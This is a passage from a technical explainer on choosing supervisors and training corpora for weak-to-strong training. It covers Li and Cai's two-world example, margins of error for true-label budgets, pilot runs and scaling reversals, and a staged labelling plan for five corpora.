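Li and Cai prove this for the choice between supervisors. They judge a supervisor by its student's error after training, not by the supervisor's own error. In their example, each input has three numbers, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 outputs 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 outputs −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2.

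Suppose the correct answer is ½u + v in world A and its negative, −½u − v, in world B. The table gives the average squared errors. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |

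In world A, supervisor 1 has the v part of the answer right. Its student leaves that part out, which adds 1 to the error. In world B, supervisor 1 has the v part backwards, which adds 4 to its own error. Leaving v out adds only 1 to the student's error, so the gain is 3.

The inputs, the supervisors' answers and both trained students are identical in the two worlds, so we can't tell which world is real, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Any method without true labels will, in at least one of the two worlds, be wrong at least half the time about whether supervisor 1's student improves on supervisor 1.

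The example also shows why a large gain is a poor reason to choose a supervisor. In each world, the supervisor with a gain of 3 produces the worse student. Similarly, a corpus with a higher PGR can produce a less accurate model.

A few true labels can be enough for a sound choice. If the team knew that one of these two worlds was real, one label would do, because the correct answers have opposite signs on every input. Suppose instead the team knew only that correct answers lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and wanted the best weighting of the two supervisors. Without labels, equal weighting is the safest choice, and its error is 0.25 above the minimum. With n noiseless labels, Li and Cai's bound on the expected excess error is 2.25/n, so ten labels guarantee a lower expected error than equal weighting. With more supervisors, the bound grows with the number of independent differences between their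 students (at most four for five supervisors), not with the size of the student model.

These results assume squared error and a linear learner that is the same for every supervisor. They cover a linear layer trained with squared error on a network's fixed activations, but not fine-tuning a whole language model. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

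### From supervisors to corpora

Part of Li and Cai's argument applies to any two trained models that sometimes disagree, though their paper doesn't cover corpora. Suppose one copy of the large model has trained on news reports and another on forum threads, and they give different answers on 100 of 1,000 unlabelled abstracts. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right each time they disagree. The news model is 4 points more accurate overall if it is right in 70 of those cases, and 4 points less accurate if it is right in 30.

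The texts, pseudolabels, confidences and overlap flags are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them will rank the same corpus first in both and be wrong in one. Label-free scores can still work if an assumption rules out one of the cases. Overlap detection assumes that the weak model is usually right where there is an easy pattern, and that the flags are about equally accurate on every corpus. The team can't check either assumption without human help.

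The results on label costs also apply to finished models, because they hold for any fixed set of candidates. But Li and Cai's formula for predicting a student from its supervisor's errors does not apply to corpora. It assumes that every supervisor labels the same inputs, whereas each corpus contains different inputs.

Their shortcut for mixtures doesn't apply either. In their setting, training on a blend of two supervisors' labels gives the same blend of the two students, so nobody has to train that blended student. But a model trained on half news reports and half forum threads is not the average of two models trained on each corpus alone, so the team has to train on the mixture to find out how good it is.

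### How many true labels per corpus?

The simplest use of true labels is to check how often the weak model is right on each corpus. For a random sample of n pairs and a true accuracy p, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half:

| True labels from one corpus | Accuracy near 50% | Near 80% | Near 90% | Labels for five corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
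| 96 | ±10 points | ±8 | ±6 | 480 |
| 385 | ±5 | ±4 | ±3 | 1,925 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | ±1.9 | 5,000 |

The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 385 labels are as informative about 100,000 pairs as about a million. But the sample has to be random. If people label only the pairs that are easy to read, the estimate will be too high however many they label.

A small random sample can also miss rare material entirely. A pattern that occurs in 1 per cent of pairs is absent from about 38 per cent of random samples of 96 pairs, and from about 2 per cent of samples of 385. Li and Cai find the same limit in their setting, where the risk of a wrong choice depends on the chance that random labelling misses a rare group of inputs.

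Even an exact accuracy figure would not show how valuable a corpus is. In the earlier comparison of encyclopedia articles with news reports, the cleaner corpus was worse for teaching the hard pattern, so measuring accuracy with more true labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

The labels are more useful if labelers also note which patterns each pair contains. In a sample of 385 news reports, about 85 pairs would be hard-only, enough to estimate the weak model's accuracy on them within about 11 points. The same notes would give the overlap density within about 5 points, or within 9 points from 96 pairs. Counting patterns by hand avoids the automatic detector, whose errors can reverse a ranking when they differ between corpora. But people can count only the patterns they know to look for, and a model may use cues they overlook.

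### What can 1,000 test abstracts resolve?

To compare corpora by what models learn from them, the team needs to test the trained models on the target. If a model is about 80 per cent accurate, testing it on 1,000 labelled abstracts estimates its accuracy to within 2.5 points. If the team tested two such models on separate sets of 1,000, the margin for the difference in accuracy would be 3.5 points.

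Testing both models on the same abstracts is better than testing each on different ones, because their shared successes and failures cancel out. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about 1.96 × √(q/n), where n is the number of abstracts and q is the share on which exactly one model is right. If q is 10 per cent, 1,000 abstracts give a margin of 2 points. The team would detect a true gap of about 2.8 points four times out of five.

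The team can reduce the labelling further by labelling only the abstracts on which the two models disagree. When the models give the same answer, the true label can't affect which of them is better. If the team runs both models on 5,000 unlabelled abstracts and they disagree on 500, labelling those 500 gives a margin of error of 0.9 points, whereas labelling 500 abstracts at random would give 2.8. But labels on disagreements alone don't measure either model's overall accuracy.

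Training twice on the same corpus gives two different models, so a difference between two models may not reflect a difference between their corpora. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard deviation between repeated runs of billion-parameter models was as high as 2 points of accuracy for some corpora. Even if it is only 1 point, this variation alone gives the difference between two single runs a margin of error of 2.8 points. Adding the error from 1,000 test abstracts raises the margin to 3.4. Beyond 1,000 abstracts, a second run on each corpus will often help more than another thousand labels.

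### Pilot runs

A pilot run is a small training run on a sample of one corpus. The team has the weak model label the sample, trains a fresh copy of the large model on it, and scores that copy on a reference set of abstracts with true labels. The team repeats this for each corpus and uses the scores to predict which corpus will be best at full size. Guha and colleagues ranked the OpenThoughts sources this way.

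Small pilot runs can predict fairly well which corpus will be better for a larger model. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained 1,050 language models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the corpora with models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, identified the better corpus at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute. How well this worked depended on the test. Small models predicted results on ARC-Easy with a tiny fraction of the final compute, but had almost no predictive value for BoolQ.

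Those experiments used smaller models to save compute. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same 25 corpora, notes that benchmark accuracy at small scale is noisy or no better than chance. That is one reason for the team to keep the large model and shrink the sample instead. Another is that a model that can't interpret a hazard ratio can't show what a corpus would teach the large model about hazard ratios.

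### When the ranking reverses

Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the amount of data in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*. They started from a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model and continued training for between 2.1 billion and 75 billion tokens. A tenth of the tokens came from the source under test and the rest from the usual pretraining mixture. They then subtracted the score of an equally long run without the new source, so that extra training alone would not count as a benefit, and fitted a curve to the differences.

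In one comparison of medical text, web pages that a language model had rephrased did better at small scale than pages chosen by a quality filter. The benefit of the rephrased pages then levelled off while that of the filtered pages kept growing and eventually overtook it. A team that had run only the small test would have chosen the wrong source. Two sources of synthetic mathematics problems showed a similar but weaker reversal.

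Ostapenko and colleagues suggest that the rephrased text levelled off because it was less varied, and they found fewer distinct word sequences in it. Among the team's corpora, school reading tests written to a template might behave the same way. However, most points on the curves are single runs, and the rephrased text gave especially variable results at small scale.

An invented example shows what the team should look for. The figures are points of accuracy gained on abstracts:

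| Pseudolabelled pairs | Reading tests | News reports |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 8,000 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 36,000 | 9.1 | 11.7 |

Scores rise by half a point with each doubling of the reading tests and by 1.25 points with each doubling of the news reports. A single pilot at 2,000 pairs would make the reading tests look better, although the news reports end up 2.6 points ahead. Pilots at two sizes would be enough to show the difference in slope if the scores had no noise.

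Noise makes extrapolation much less reliable. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) through runs at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs gives a prediction at 36,000 with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Runs at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 reduce that to 1.6. Closely spaced pilots are therefore of little use for forecasting, even when the curve fits them well. This may also partly explain why extrapolation did no better than a single small size in the experiments of Magnusson and colleagues.

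### How should the team score a pilot?

The format of the reference set can favour one corpus over another. Ostapenko and colleagues added multiple-choice questions to encyclopedia articles unrelated to medicine. Training on them greatly improved a model's scores on medical multiple-choice questions, but had no visible effect when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer as ordinary text. The model had learned the format of the test. The team's corpus of school reading tests could gain the same advantage if the reference questions resembled school exercises. Putting all five corpora into one format before training would reduce this risk.

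Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it counts an answer as right or wrong however close the decision was. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer often gave a better ranking than accuracy at small scale. Using this probability also made results predictable on two programming tests that were too hard for the small models to pass.

That measure could mislead with pseudolabels. A model trained on labels with 14 per cent random errors may learn to give its answers a probability of about 86 per cent, even on questions it always gets right. A corpus with cleaner labels would then score higher than a noisier one, even if the models trained on them gave the same answers. The team can use probabilities to follow one corpus as its sample grows, but should use accuracy to compare corpora.

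### Can the reference set choose single examples too?

The team might also use the reference set to choose individual pairs. *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a method for doing this when the sources' examples already have labels, some of them wrong. A bandit algorithm chooses which source to sample next. Its reward is high when training on the sampled examples is expected to reduce error on the reference set. The method then keeps the most promising examples, favoring those whose labels match those of similar reference examples.

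Across eight text classification tasks, the method kept a fifth of the examples and reached an average F1 of 75.4, compared with 71.1 for a random fifth and 77.8 for all the data. Four of the tasks used 512 reference labels and another 256 for tuning. The other four, all on product reviews, used 256 for each purpose. When Zhang and colleagues sampled the sources evenly instead of choosing them with the bandit, the average fell by only 0.5 points.

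The method was much less useful with fewer true labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks: classifying TREC questions by the kind of answer they ask for, and classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sources had either clean labels or a mixture, with up to half of the labels in a source corrupted.

| Task and sources | Random choice | Method with 128 reference labels | Method with 512 |
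|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, clean | 80.0 | 62.4 | 76.9 |
| TREC, mixed | 70.2 | 56.5 | 71.0 |
| Film reviews, clean | 69.5 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Film reviews, mixed | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.2 |

With 128 labels, the method was worse than random choice in all four cases, even when tuned separately for the small reference set. With 512, it was better only on the mixed sources. Its advantage on TREC was far smaller than the variation between runs, so the benefit is clear only on the film reviews. In the main comparison, also with 512 reference labels, the method beat random choice on TREC by 12 points, so its benefit can vary greatly between experiments.

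These results come from small classifiers with randomly corrupted labels, whereas a weak model's errors are not random. Still, a few hundred true labels are probably better used to choose among five corpora than to make thousands of choices among single examples, because each extra choice is another chance to fit the peculiarities of a small reference set.

### A plan for five corpora

Suppose the team can get 50,000 pseudolabels and about 1,500 true labels. It sets aside 2,000 abstracts for testing only. The plan below assumes that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. The last column gives the result that would make the team change the plan.

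| Stage | True labels | Pseudolabels | Examples in training runs | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines | 400 | 0 | 6,000 | The large model is already accurate enough |
| 2. Audit | 384 | 0 | 0 | The weak model does little better than guess even where there is an easy pattern |
| 3. Five pilots | 480 | 10,000 | 25,000 | A corpus is well behind and not catching up |
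| 4. Two finalists | 120 | 12,000 | 32,000 | The curves cross, or neither corpus beats the baseline |
| 5. Remaining budget | 120 | 28,000 | 102,000 | Accuracy stops rising |
| Total | 1,504 | 50,000 | 165,000 | |

People label 400 of the 2,000 test abstracts, chosen at random. The team then scores three baselines: the small model, the untrained large model, and the large model after two training runs on the encyclopedia labels the team already has (say 3,000 of them). The last score matters most because those true labels, which the team bought to train the small model, might be enough to train the large one without pseudolabels.

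For the audit, people label 96 pairs from each of the other four corpora, and note the patterns in those pairs and in the labelled abstracts from the fifth. The pairs come from the pilot samples, so they don't use up any more of the corpora. The team should drop a corpus if the weak model is close to guessing on pairs with an easy pattern, or if people find almost no pairs with a hard pattern that the large model needs to learn. Low overall accuracy is not a reason to drop a corpus, because its overlap points may still have good labels.

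The team pilots five corpora. For each, the weak model labels 2,000 pairs, and the team trains the large model twice on 500 of them and twice on all 2,000. If the resulting 20 models all agree on 70 per cent of the test abstracts, the team needs true labels only for the other 600, and about 120 of those already have them. For two corpora whose models disagree on a tenth of the abstracts, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points, mostly from variation between runs. The team keeps the leader and one other corpus, preferably one that is close behind and improving quickly with more pairs.

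The team can also use the same 10,000 pairs to check the overlap detector. If the detector ranks all five corpora in the same order as the pilots, the team has some reason to trust it, since a random order would match only once in 120 times. The team could then use overlap density and the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose later batches without a training run for each one.

The team extends the samples from the two finalist corpora to 8,000 pairs each and again trains twice on each. It then extrapolates both curves to 36,000 pairs, the most that either corpus could supply within the budget. The difference between the two forecasts has a margin of error of about 3 points, so if they differ by less than that, the team should divide the remaining budget equally between the corpora. If neither corpus beats the large model trained on encyclopedia labels, and neither curve is still rising, the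 team should stop and spend the money on true labels for abstracts.

If one corpus is clearly ahead, the team assigns it the first 14,000 of the remaining pseudolabels, trains on that corpus's 22,000 pairs, and compares the result with the forecast. If accuracy has levelled off, the last 14,000 go to the other finalist. At the end, the team trains one model on the leading corpus alone and another on both finalists, because the pilots can't show whether a mixture would be better. To publish the winner's accuracy, the team needs fresh true labels, since the winning score on the test abstracts will be slightly too high.

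Exploration sacrifices little performance. The three rejected corpora use up only 6,000 pseudolabels, and those from the runner-up can still go into the final training set. Even if the team uses none of them, training on 36,000 pairs instead of 50,000 loses about 0.6 points at the rate of growth assumed for the news reports, whereas choosing the reading tests by mistake would have lost 2.6. Training is the larger burden, since it takes more than three times as much compute as a single run on all 50,000 pairs. Most of that compute is wasted if the five corpora turn out to be nearly equal in value.

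A team with only 500 true labels should skip most of the audit and keep the pilots. The pilots measure how accurate the large model becomes on abstracts, which is what the team wants to know, while the audit helps explain why a corpus is good or bad.
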